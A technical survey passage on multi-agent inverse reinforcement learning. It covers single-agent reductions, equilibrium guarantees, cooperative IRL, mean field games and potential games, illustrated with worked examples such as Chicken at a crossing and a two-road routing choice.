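If the row driver at the crossing always swerves and the column driver always goes straight, for example, each of the two resulting inequalities contains only one driver's payoffs. The same holds in games with many steps. For deterministic equilibria, Freihaut and Ramponi write each agent's feasible rewards explicitly. In the notation used here, and with one correction, their formula is

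Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − Lᵢ(s, a),

where a is a joint action, Vᵢ is any function of the state, and Lᵢ is the loss from departing from the observed play. The loss is zero for the observed joint action and at least zero if agent i alone departs from it. If any other agent departs, Lᵢ can be any number, positive or negative. (The printed lemma sets it to zero in that case, which contradicts the paper's own example, where those payoffs are free.) Apart from the known transition probabilities, everything on the right-hand side belongs to agent i.

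The problem also separates when agents are not perfectly rational, because at a quantal response equilibrium each agent's softmax condition contains only that agent's reward. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) starts from this condition. For each agent, it learns a function that estimates the long-run value of every joint action.

The induced MDP assumes that the agents choose independently of one another, given the state. Suppose a traffic light tells one driver to go and the other to swerve, with the roles reversed half the time. An observer who overlooks the light would estimate that each driver goes straight half the time, independently of the other. Against such an opponent, the row driver's average payoff would be −0.5 for swerving and −4.5 for going straight, so going straight half the time would look like a serious mistake. Including the light in the state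 solves the problem.

### The algorithm

Fu and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm, which they call the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction (IESAR). It has four steps:

1. Estimate every agent's policy from the demonstrations, for example by behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict an agent's action from the state.
2. For agent i, hold the other agents at their estimated policies. This gives agent i's induced MDP.
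3. Run a single-agent IRL method on agent i's behaviour in that MDP and keep the resulting reward function R̂ᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other agent.

The algorithm never computes an equilibrium, but it does need the estimated policies, because IRL compares the observed policy with alternatives. To evaluate an alternative policy for agent i, the observer must know how the other agents would act in the states that policy leads to. A one-step game has no later states, so the other agents' recorded actions are enough.

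Several single-agent methods would do for step 3. In their experiments Fu and colleagues solve

min over θ, with ‖θ‖ ≤ c, of max over π of [R_θ(π) − R_θ(πᵢ)],

where R_θ(π) is the return of policy π in the induced MDP under a reward function with parameters θ. The expression in brackets is the amount agent i could gain by switching from its observed policy to π. Its maximum is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the observed policy is optimal. The procedure alternates between improving π for several steps and adjusting θ for one. A reward of zero everywhere also brings the maximum down to zero, so the observer has to keep the reward from shrinking as well as from growing.

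### Utility matching and the first guarantee

The analysis rests on a requirement called utility matching. Let πᵢ be the observed policy, R̂ᵢ the reward inferred from it, and π̂ᵢ any policy that reinforcement learning might return for R̂ᵢ. The combination of an IRL method and a reinforcement learning method is ε-utility matching if

|R(π̂ᵢ) − R(πᵢ)| ≤ ε

for every reward function R in a chosen class. The observer doesn't know the true reward, so the learned policy has to earn about as much as the observed one under every candidate. This excludes the zero reward, for which reinforcement learning could return any policy at all. Methods that match average feature values meet the requirement when rewards are weighted sums of those features, because policies with similar feature averages then have similar returns.

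Fu and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that if utility matching holds in every agent's induced MDP, the observed policies form an ε-equilibrium of the inferred rewards, meaning that their Nash gap under those rewards is at most ε. The proof uses the policy π̂ᵢ, which is optimal for R̂ᵢ when the other agents keep to their observed policies. By utility matching, the observed policy πᵢ has a return under R̂ᵢ within ε of π̂ᵢ's. Agent i therefore can't gain more than ε by deviating, and the same argument applies to every other agent. The theorem does not require the game to have a unique equilibrium.

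Utility matching is hard to satisfy when agents randomise. Suppose both drivers play the mixed equilibrium and swerve with probability 0.9. Randomising is optimal only if swerving and going straight give the same reward on average over the opponent's actions. Every policy, including always going straight, is then optimal for the inferred reward, and the returns no longer match.

A maximum-entropy method with λ = 1 avoids this by inferring a reward for swerving that is about 2.2 higher than for going straight, which gives swerving a softmax probability of 0.9. But the proof of Theorem 4.1 no longer applies, because a softmax policy does not maximise the reward. A driver with these inferred rewards could gain 0.22 by always swerving, so the observed play is a quantal response equilibrium of the inferred rewards but not a Nash equilibrium.

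### Strong rationality in one-step games

Theorem 4.1 concerns the observed policies. An observer may also want to know what happens when all the learned policies play together, since each was trained only against the demonstrators. For this, Fu and colleagues use a criterion from matrix games. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, called predicted behaviour strongly rational if it gives the agents no more reason to deviate than the observed behaviour does, whatever their preferences are. They showed that if a prediction fails this test, there are preferences under which the agents would prefer the observed behaviour to the predicted one. Fu and colleagues allow a margin, so that a joint policy π̂ is ε-strongly rational if

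Nash gap(π̂) − Nash gap(π) ≤ ε

for every choice of reward functions from the class, with both gaps computed under the same rewards.

According to their Theorem 4.2, the learned policies in a one-step game with N agents are 2Nε-strongly rational. The theorem assumes utility matching and a class of rewards rich enough to include every function of one agent's action that results from averaging payoffs over the others' strategies. The proof replaces the demonstrators by learned policies one at a time:

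- In a one-step game, the others' strategies affect an agent only by changing its averaged payoffs. All such payoffs are in the class, so the learned and observed policies earn within ε of each other whatever the others do.
- Replacing one agent's policy therefore changes any given agent's return by at most ε, and replacing all N changes it by at most Nε.
- The best return an agent could get by deviating depends only on the other N − 1 policies, so it changes by at most (N − 1)ε.
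- The Nash gap is the largest difference between an agent's best return and its actual return, so it rises by at most (2N − 1)ε, which the theorem rounds up to 2Nε.

Suppose each learned policy at the crossing chooses the wrong action 1% of the time, so the row driver swerves and the column driver goes straight, each with probability 0.99. Payoffs range from −10 to +1, so a 1% error changes a return by at most 0.11. With ε = 0.11 and two agents, the bound is 0.44. The actual Nash gap is about 0.09, and nearly all of it comes from the row driver's occasional crashes.

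A corollary applies the theorem to the true rewards. If the demonstrators were within δ of an equilibrium under these rewards, the learned policies are within 2Nε + δ of one. The observer doesn't need to know the true rewards, because strong rationality covers every reward function in the class.

### Why the second guarantee stops at one-step games

Theorem 4.2 requires that agents cannot influence each other's transitions. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true in a Markov game. An agent that can affect the next state can move the others into states that never occur in the demonstrations.

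Suppose the row driver can turn off the main road at the start and spend H steps on a side road. Both drivers get 0 on the main road. At each step on the side road, the column driver chooses to block the row driver or give way. Blocking gives the row driver −1 and the column driver +1, while giving way gives the row driver +1 and the column driver 0. The real column driver would block, so the real row driver stays on the main road and the recordings never include the side road.

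Suppose the learned column policy always gives way on the side road. While the row driver stays on the main road, this policy earns exactly the demonstrator's return under every reward function, so utility matching holds with ε = 0. An inferred column reward of zero on the side road would fit the recordings and allow this policy. But the row driver could now gain H by turning off, whereas the demonstrators' Nash gap was zero, so the bound of 2Nε, which would also be zero, fails. Small errors can cause the same problem without deliberate deviation. If the row driver's learned policy turns off once in a hundred runs, the outcome of those runs depends on behaviour by the column driver that the observer has never seen.

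*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for a mediator who recommends actions to a group, as a navigation app recommends routes. In the game it constructs, the learned recommendations reproduce the demonstrated states and joint actions exactly, yet an agent's incentive to disobey grows in proportion to the number of steps. More data from the same demonstrators would not help, because the state missing from the demonstrations occurs only when an agent disobeys. Any method that only matches observed behaviour has this difficulty. It does not come from inferring the agents' rewards separately, since the method that fails in this example treats the group as a whole.

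Demonstrations that cover every state remove the obstacle. If each state makes up at least a share β of the demonstrators' time, Tang and colleagues bound the added incentive to deviate by a multiple of εuH/β, where ε is the imitation error per step and u limits how much a single step can reduce an agent's long-run reward. This bound is weak when some states are rare. Their first algorithm, MALICE, removes the factor 1/β by giving more weight to demonstrations from states that a deviation would make common. Their second algorithm, BLADES, does not need the demonstrations to cover every state, but it requires querying the expert for recommendations in the states that deviations reach.

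Agents at a quantal response equilibrium choose every action with positive probability, so Freihaut and Ramponi argue that these agents provide coverage automatically. But that probability may be tiny. In one of the crossing's equilibria at λ = 1, the row driver goes straight only about once in 500 encounters.

Fu and colleagues also tested the method on a pursuit game with many steps, where the learned policies came close to equilibrium despite the lack of a guarantee.

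### Errors in the estimated policies

Both theorems assume that the observer knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. Theorem 4.3 covers the case in which the observer only has estimates, written π̃. It assumes that no reward exceeds r_max in size and that, in every state, each agent's estimated policy is within c of the real one in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions). If agent i's reward and policy are learned against the estimates, then

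|R(π̂ᵢ, π̃₋ᵢ) − R(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)| ≤ ε + 2 r_max N c / (1 − γ)².

The added error grows linearly with the number of agents, since each estimated policy can introduce mistakes. It also grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), because mistakes accumulate. After t steps, the chance that the estimated opponents have led play to a different state than the real ones would have is at most about t(N − 1)c, and once that happens, every later reward may differ.

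With two agents, rewards between −1 and 1, and an error of c = 0.01, the added term is 4 at γ = 0.9, where returns lie between −10 and 10. At γ = 0.99 the term is 400, which exceeds the full range of returns (−100 to 100), so the bound is useless. The bound describes the worst case, and real errors may be much smaller.

It is hard to make the estimates accurate in every state, because the observer can check behavioural cloning's predictions only in states that the demonstrators visited. A mistake in an unvisited state can distort the inferred rewards. Suppose the observer wrongly predicts that the column driver would give way on the side road. The row driver then appears to turn down an easy gain, so the observer has to infer that the row driver dislikes the side road, when in fact the row driver stays away to avoid being blocked.

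The reduction can be sensitive to noisy recordings, as a version for continuous control shows. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers players who react to the current state. The method estimates each player's control law (its policy), substitutes the other players' control laws into the equations of motion, and then fits one player's cost function at a time. In the paper's simulation, two players jointly tilt a beam to control a rolling ball. The table gives the largest error in the reproduced state trajectories, as a share of the largest true value. The right-hand column is for players who commit to a plan in advance, in which case the observer does not need to estimate control laws.

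| Signal-to-noise ratio | Players who react to the state | Players who plan in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 25 decibels | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| 20 decibels | 30.1% | 3.6% |

The two columns come from different trajectories, and the simulation didn't isolate the cause of the difference. Errors in the estimated control laws are a plausible explanation, because they enter the other player's inference problem. Even without noise, the estimate of one weight for the first reacting player was −0.375 instead of 1, although the reproduced trajectories were accurate.

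### The crossing experiment

Fu and colleagues tested their method on Chicken, using the equilibrium in which the row driver swerves and the column driver goes straight. They let each inferred reward depend only on the driver's own action and required the absolute values of each driver's four table entries to sum to 1. The method returned this game:

| | Column driver swerves | Column driver goes straight |
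|---|---|---|
| Row driver swerves | 0.255, −0.233 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| Row driver goes straight | −0.245, −0.233 | −0.245, 0.267 |

The policies learned from these rewards match the demonstrated ones exactly, and their Nash gap is zero under both the inferred and the true rewards. The inferred game fully accounts for this equilibrium, and the theorems for one-step games hold.

The inferred game is quite different from Chicken. The row driver prefers swerving and the column driver prefers going straight, whatever the other driver does. It has one equilibrium instead of three, and no conflict between the drivers. Fu and colleagues describe it as a cooperative game, although neither driver's payoff depends on the other's action. If the column driver started to swerve, the inferred row driver would keep swerving, while the real one would go straight.

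The observer can also learn very little from the sizes of the inferred rewards. The method only requires the row driver's reward for swerving to be at least as high as the reward for going straight, so rewards of 0.4 and 0.1 would have fitted equally well. Under the true payoffs, the row driver would lose 9 by switching actions and the column driver would lose 1. In the inferred game, both would lose 0.5, because the method sets the scale separately for each driver.

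### Estimating agents separately and restricting their rewards

The experiment infers each agent's reward separately and also restricts that reward to depend only on the agent's own action. The first choice does not require the second. Each agent's equilibrium condition allows a reward Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) that depends on the joint action, and the observer can give such a function to the IRL method and average it over the other agents' policies whenever the method needs the return of a policy. Fu and colleagues present the restriction as a consequence of the reduction, because a single-agent algorithm has no input for other agents' actions, but in the pursuit game they used a reward network that takes both players' actions as input.

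The continuous-control method also keeps the two choices separate. Its features may depend on every player's controls. When the observer substitutes the other players' control laws, the features depend only on the state and one player's control, but the weights still apply to the original features. In the ball-and-beam simulation, though, each player's cost depended only on the state and that player's own control.

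The distinction matters when the observer has recordings of more than one equilibrium. Suppose that the row driver swerves for the column driver every morning and the roles are reversed every afternoon, while the payoffs stay the same. If the row driver's reward depends only on the row driver's own action, the morning data require swerving to be at least as good as going straight and the afternoon data require the opposite. Only a constant reward satisfies both. With a reward for joint actions, and the row driver's action written first, the conditions are

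R₁(swerve, straight) ≥ R₁(straight, straight)
R₁(straight, swerve) ≥ R₁(swerve, swerve),

and the true payoffs of Chicken satisfy both. The observer can still infer the column driver's reward separately. If all the recordings come from one equilibrium, both kinds of reward fit equally well, and the data leave the additional entries of the joint-action reward undetermined.

An observer can sometimes infer each player's reward separately even when the problem is not single-agent IRL. In the adversarial equilibrium that Lin and colleagues study, no player gains by deviating and no player loses when the opponent deviates. None of the constraints on the column player's reward involve the row player's reward, so the observer can solve for the two separately. But the condition that the column player doesn't lose when the row player deviates compares what the column player gets under different actions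 by the row player. The column player's induced MDP can't represent this comparison, because it averages over the row player's actions.

### What separate estimation discards

An observer may know how the agents' rewards are related, for instance that the game is zero-sum. Inferring the rewards one at a time ignores this information. Take matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match, the column player wins if they differ, and in equilibrium both choose at random with equal probability. Write r(H, T) for the row player's payoff when the row player shows heads and the column player shows tails. The row player is indifferent between heads and tails if

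r(H, H) + r(H, T) = r(T, H) + r(T, T).

Many rewards satisfy this equation, including one that pays the row player 3 whenever the column player shows heads and 0 otherwise. If the observer knows that the game is zero-sum, the column player's indifference gives a second equation for the same function:

r(H, H) + r(T, H) = r(H, T) + r(T, T).

Together, the two equations imply r(H, H) = r(T, T) and r(H, T) = r(T, H), so the payoff can depend only on whether the coins match. The observer now knows the structure of the game, but not who wins or how much is at stake. Separate estimation produces one equation for each player's own payoffs and never combines the two.

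The loss is greater if each reward depends only on the agent's own action. In a one-step game, two such rewards can be equal, or sum to zero, for every joint action only if both are constant. The method therefore can't return a nontrivial shared or zero-sum reward.

Relations between rewards can also reduce the number of unknowns. Waugh and colleagues describe each player's payoff for an outcome by K features and use the same K weights for all players. In traffic, this would mean assuming that a minute's delay matters equally to every driver. All the recordings then help estimate the same K weights. Separate estimation has to determine N × K weights, using only one agent's conditions for each set of K. Common weights also put all the payoffs on one scale, so the observer can compare what different agents have at stake.

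Some assumptions about behaviour link the agents' rewards even if the rewards are otherwise unrelated. For instance, Lin and colleagues' utilitarian concepts put a condition on the sum of the rewards, which does not split into one condition per agent. An observer who uses such a link has to infer the rewards together, but can still hold the observed policies fixed instead of searching for an equilibrium.

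## When can a whole group be treated as one decision maker?

An observer can fit one reward function to the whole group, as if a single decision maker chose everyone's actions. This works if the group's behaviour maximises some function of the joint actions. The observer then recovers that function, up to the usual single-agent ambiguities. This function may be a reward that all the agents share, or it may be a quantity that no agent cares about and that doesn't measure how well the group is doing.

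### Agents who share one reward

Suppose all agents have the same reward function R(s, a), where a is the joint action. A central controller who chose a would face an ordinary MDP. Any joint policy optimal in this MDP is also a Nash equilibrium of the agents' game, because an agent who deviates alone produces another joint policy, which cannot have a higher return.

The converse is false. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive the payoff in the table.

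| | Column player chooses A | Column player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses A | 2 | 0 |
| Row player chooses B | 0 | 1 |

Both players choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1. If the recordings show a pair who always choose B, the equilibrium conditions require R(B, B) to be at least as high as R(A, B) and R(B, A), but don't constrain R(A, A). The controller model adds the condition R(B, B) ≥ R(A, A), which is false. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, and an observer who trusted the model would advise the pair to keep choosing B.

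The error can be worse if the players randomise. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 1/3, so they meet at A in 1/9 of encounters and at B in 4/9, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 2/9. A maximum-entropy controller model with λ = 1 sets the reward of each joint action to the logarithm of its frequency, plus a constant, so it would rank meeting at A, the best outcome, below either mismatch.

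When agents share a reward, the controller model is correct only if they also play a joint optimum. This is plausible for a team that plans together, but less plausible for people who follow an old convention.

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the requirement that the agents have identical rewards. They assume that a controller maximises a weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ of the agents' rewards and that the observer knows the weights. The controller's optimality conditions depend on the rewards only through this sum, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which agent benefits. With equal weights, for example, adding 5 to one agent's reward for some joint action and subtracting 5 from another's would not change the controller's behaviour.

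Natarajan and colleagues simulate traffic signals at four intersections. Each signal has four settings, and its state records whether the traffic waiting for each setting is low, medium or high, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states. The four signals have about 43 million joint states, too many for one optimisation problem. The researchers therefore assume equal weights and a separate state space for each signal, which lets them solve one problem per signal and then combine the inferred rewards in a central controller.

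The demonstrations came from hand-written priority rules, with about 15,000 state-action pairs per signal. Under these rules the number of vehicles at the intersections kept growing, while a controller trained on the inferred rewards held it nearly constant. This supports the claim that the inferred rewards were useful for controlling the signals. It does not support Natarajan and colleagues' stronger conclusion that their method learns the correct reward function, because the hand-written rules did not come from a reward function that the inferred rewards could be compared with. The model also assumes that the demonstrations maximise a joint objective for traffic, which the rules did not do.

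### Teams in which one member knows the reward

Agents can share a reward even when only some of them know what it is. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. This reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows, such as which of several meals the human wants. The robot has to infer θ from the human's actions during the game.

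Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the planning problem to a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision maker can't see the full state and acts on a probability distribution over possible states. The decision maker is an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule that gives the human an action for each possible θ. The action the human takes is then evidence about θ.

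"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that its two-player game between a human and a robot can be reduced to a POMDP with a single coordinator. For any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same return. The POMDP has only |S| · |Θ| hidden states, where S is the set of world states and Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, because the human's reward parameter θ is the only private information. In a general team problem, the hidden state would also have to include everything each agent had observed so far.

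The coordinator, however, has very many actions, because there are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| possible rules for a human with action set Aᴴ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a human and a robot cooking together. At each step, each adds bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 actions, and with ten it would have more than four million.

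Malik and colleagues reduce the planner's options to the robot's four actions. Since the human knows both θ and the state, the planner can compute the human's best action given the robot's planned responses and discard every other rule for the human's actions. Their method also allows the human to be imperfectly rational, as long as the probability of each action depends only on the actions' long-run values, as in a softmax.

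A human in this game may deliberately choose an action that would be a mistake without the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a human acting alone would make two staples. A robot that expects the human to act as if alone would see two staples, conclude that θ is below 0.5, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

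In the best equilibrium of this game, the human makes one paperclip and one staple whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). An observer who ignored the robot would conclude from the same choice that the human is exactly indifferent between the two.

The coordinator's solution is the best the two can do if they agree on their policies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan and leave open how the two would choose between equally good plans. As in the game with A and B, a shared reward doesn't guarantee that the agents reach the joint optimum.

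### Large populations

A mean field game is the limit of a game among identical agents as their number goes to infinity. Each agent has its own state s and action a. Its reward r(s, a, μ) also depends on the mean field μ, which is the distribution of the population over states, and its transitions may depend on μ too. A single agent is too small to change μ. In equilibrium, the policy π is optimal for an agent that takes μ as given, and μ is the distribution that results when every agent follows π.

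A mean field game can be turned into an MDP in two ways. The first holds the mean field μ fixed and models a single agent's decisions, which gives that agent's induced MDP. The second models a controller who chooses a policy for everyone. The state is then μ, the action is the policy that all agents follow at that step, and the reward is the population's average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that the controller's MDP is a valid reduction only in the fully cooperative setting, where every agent wants to maximise the average reward. The first IRL method for mean field games had used this reduction for such games in general.

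A choice between two roads shows how large the error can be. Road B always costs a driver 1. Road A costs k times its share of the traffic, written x, and the true value of k is 2. Selfish drivers switch roads until both cost the same, so 2x = 1 and the traffic splits evenly. Everyone then pays 1. A controller would instead minimise the average cost

kx² + (1 − x),

which is lowest at x = 1/(2k). With k = 2, the controller would send only a quarter of the drivers along road A, for an average cost of 0.875.

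An observer who sees the even split and assumes a controller solves 1/(2k) = 1/2 and gets k = 1, half the true value. An observer who takes the view of one driver reasons that both roads must cost the same, so k/2 = 1 and k = 2. (This depends on knowing that the cost of road A is proportional to its traffic. A fixed cost of 1 on road A would explain the even split equally well.)

Chen and colleagues describe the social optimum, the policy with the highest average reward, as an equilibrium, and add that a unique equilibrium must be the social optimum. The road example contradicts both statements. Its only equilibrium is the even split, and at the social optimum road A costs just 0.5, so drivers on road B would want to switch. Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023) also note in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* that social optima and equilibria generally differ. The correction strengthens Chen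 and colleagues' main result, because the controller's MDP can fail even when there is only one equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues' own method takes the individual view. It estimates μ from the recordings, holds it fixed, and looks for a reward under which no policy does better than the observed one. They compared it with the controller's view in five simulated games, each with 100 agents and 50 steps. The demonstrators played an equilibrium in three games and a social optimum in the other two. After inferring rewards from ten plays of each game, they changed the transition probabilities and computed the socially optimal policy under each inferred reward. The table gives the KL divergence, summed over states and steps, between each of these policies and the one the true reward would produce (zero means they are identical). The figures are means and spreads over ten runs.

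| Game | Demonstrators | Individual view | Controller's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in product quality | Equilibrium | 0.305 ± 0.017 | 1.130 ± 0.334 |
| Malware spread | Equilibrium | 0.411 ± 0.025 | 1.466 ± 1.322 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Equilibrium | 7.089 ± 0.541 | 7.550 ± 0.841 |
| Virus infection | Social optimum | 1.544 ± 0.012 | 1.892 ± 0.237 |
| Left or right | Social optimum | 0.683 ± 0.035 | 0.734 ± 0.373 |

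The controller's view gave more than three times the error of the individual view in the investment and malware games, but in rock-paper-scissors the difference was smaller than the spread. The returns differed less than the policies did. In the malware game, for example, the true reward led to a return of −18.06, compared with −18.52 for the individual view and −19.15 for the controller's view.

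Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. One play gives the individual method 100 trajectories but gives the controller method only one observation of the population's behavior. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why their individual method also needed fewer plays when the demonstrators cooperated. They found the same pattern in a simulated battle between two groups of 64 agents. The individual method was more accurate there when agents had their own rewards, and it needed fewer plays in both versions.

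The individual view also has a weakness, which Ramponi and colleagues analyse for imitation. If the population affects only the rewards, single-agent imitation methods keep guarantees similar to their usual ones. If it also affects the transitions, as when traffic slows everyone down, small errors in the learned policy shift the population, which changes where every agent goes next. The upper bounds on error that Ramponi and colleagues derive for this case grow exponentially with the number of steps, though the actual errors may be much smaller.

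### Partly cooperative populations and other recent work

Real populations may be neither selfish nor fully cooperative. Suppose each driver in the road example gives weight h to the cost their choice imposes on others, with h = 0 for a selfish driver and h = 1 for a fully cooperative one. Joining road A has a cost of kx for the driver and a total cost of kx for the others, so drivers switch until (1 + h)kx = 1. The even split (x = 1/2) then implies (1 + h)k = 2. Selfish drivers with k = 2 fit this equation, as do fully cooperative drivers with k = 1 and every combination in between, so we can't tell from the recording which is right.

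*Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi, 2026) gives conditions under which an observer can distinguish agents' altruism from their cost of effort. In its model, the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, and each agent's equilibrium action is a multiple of its own state plus a term that depends only on time. The observer can infer the cost of effort from the multiple, and then altruism from the time-dependent term. The observer, imagined as a regulator, must already know the model's other coefficients. These include the size of the charge that depends on the population's average, which is needed because altruism affects the equilibrium only through its product with that charge.

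Other work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes different assumptions:

- *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) infers costs for populations that do maximise a social objective, the case in which the controller's view is correct.
- Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, study random shocks that hit the whole population at once. The mean field is then no longer a fixed sequence that the observer can estimate once, and in three simulated environments, policies that ignored its current value failed to capture the equilibrium.
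- *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* drops the assumption that all demonstrations come from agents with the same objective, and infers rewards for several tasks with a similar structure without being told which task each demonstration belongs to.

### Potential games

Selfish drivers don't minimise their average cost, but their behaviour does minimise something. Consider the function

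kx²/2 + (1 − x).

The function's slope is kx − 1, which is the extra cost to one driver of taking road A instead of road B. The function is lowest where this difference is zero, at x = 1/k. An observer who fits the function to the even split, x = 1/2, gets k = 2, the true value.

A game with such a function is called a potential game. Formally, it has an exact potential Φ if, for every agent i and every change in that agent's action,

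Rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

A single function thus measures what any agent gains by deviating alone. An ordinal potential only has to rise whenever the deviating agent gains, and the size of the rise need not match the gain. For costs, as in the road example, the potential is the negative of the function above. These potentials are unrelated to the ones used in reward shaping.

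Any joint action that maximises Φ is a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium maximises Φ. In the game with A and B, the shared payoff is itself a potential, and the players can settle on B, an equilibrium that does not maximise it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a condition that rules this out for continuous actions, which is that the potential is smooth and strictly concave. The potential then has a single maximiser, which is the only pure Nash equilibrium, so selfish agents behave exactly like one decision maker with reward Φ. *Learning Rationality in Potential Games* (2023) presents an algorithm for estimating the parameters of potential games.

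The crossing is also a potential game, with this potential:

| | Column driver swerves | Column driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row driver swerves | 0 | 1 |
| Row driver goes straight | 1 | −8 |

For example, if the column driver goes straight, the row driver's payoff is 9 lower from going straight than from swerving, and Φ is also 9 lower, at −8 instead of 1. The mixed equilibrium, unlike the two pure equilibria, doesn't maximise Φ.

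The potential Φ also explains Yu and colleagues' best-response process, in which drivers take turns reacting to each other's current actions. In a potential game, each driver's softmax rule stays the same if Φ replaces the driver's own payoff. The long-run frequency of each joint action is therefore proportional to exp(Φ/λ), which at λ = 1 gives the crash rate of one in 19,000 reported earlier. A maximum-entropy controller model fitted to these data would recover Φ up to a constant. It would not recover Φ if the drivers chose independently, as in a quantal response equilibrium, because the logarithm of each joint action's frequency would then be a sum of separate terms, one for each driver.

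Even a perfectly recovered potential doesn't measure anyone's welfare, because it captures each agent's own incentives but leaves out the harm or benefit that agents cause each other. At the crossing, Φ is 1 when only the column driver goes straight, although the row driver gets −1 and the two payoffs sum to 0. Subtracting 100 from each driver's payoff whenever the other driver goes straight wouldn't change what either driver gains by switching, so the potential and the equilibria would stay the same. But in each pure equilibrium, the driver who swerves would now get −101, and the two payoffs would sum to −100, compared with 0 if both drivers swerved.

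In the road example, the observer who assumed a controller and inferred k = 1 has the objective x² + (1 − x), the same function that selfish drivers with k = 2 minimise. This observer therefore predicts traffic correctly, even under a new charge of 0.5 on road A, which would cut that road's share to a quarter. But the observer would misjudge the charge as a policy, believing that the drivers already minimise their average cost (excluding the charge itself) and that the charge would raise it from 0.75 to about 0.81. The charge would actually lower it from 1 to 0.875.

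### Potentials in games with several states

A Markov potential game applies the definition to whole policies. For every starting state, every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, it requires

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

A Markov game can lack a potential even when the rewards in each state have one, because actions also affect which state comes next. In a delayed version of matching pennies, the players receive nothing when they show their coins, and play then moves to a state that pays the winner 1 and the loser −1. No action affects the immediate reward in any state, so a constant function is a potential for each state. But the game as a whole is still matching pennies, which has no potential. One player can always gain by switching, so the players could switch in turn, gain every time and arrive back where they started. A potential would have to rise at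 every switch and still return to its original value, which is impossible.

Two kinds of Markov game always have a potential. If all agents share one reward, the potential is their shared return. If the rewards in each state have a potential and the agents' actions don't affect the transitions, the potential of the whole game is the discounted sum of the potentials in the states that occur. In both cases the potential is the return of some reward function for joint actions, which is the kind of objective that single-agent IRL can infer. In general, a potential only has to be a function of the policies, so it may not have this form. The group can be treated as one decision maker only if the demonstrators also maximise the potential, rather than merely play an equilibrium.

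### Interchangeable agents

In a flock of birds or a swarm of identical robots, one reward function may describe every agent, even though each acts for itself. Šošić, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems*, model agents who see only their surroundings and who all follow the same policy, which maps what an agent sees to an action. Their reduction requires the following:

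- All agents have the same reward function, which depends on what the agent sees.
- If two agents swap states, they also swap observations, and the transition probabilities change in the same way.
- Swapping agents doesn't change the probability of any starting state.

Šošić and colleagues prove that any two agents who make the same observation then have the same expected return. The observer can therefore pool the recordings of all agents and only has to estimate one value function and one reward function.

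This doesn't reduce the group to an ordinary MDP, because the value of an agent's action still depends on its neighbours' policy. The method has to find a policy that is a best response when everyone else follows it too, which is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. In each round of learning, some agents follow the best policy found so far while the rest explore. The share of explorers starts at half and falls to zero over 200 iterations. Šošić and colleagues have no proof that this procedure converges, although it did in all their simulations.

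The tests used two models from physics. In the Vicsek model, 200 particles move at constant speed and repeatedly turn towards the average direction of their neighbours, with some noise. The inferred reward was highest for particles aligned with their neighbours, and particles trained on it lined up almost as well as the originals. Results were clearly better when the observer pooled data from the whole swarm than when it came from a single particle. The method performed similarly on a version of the Ising model, a grid of 10,000 atoms that each adopt the majority state among their 24 nearest neighbours. Neither model has a true reward function, so the tests could only check that the inferred reward looked sensible and reproduced the behaviour.

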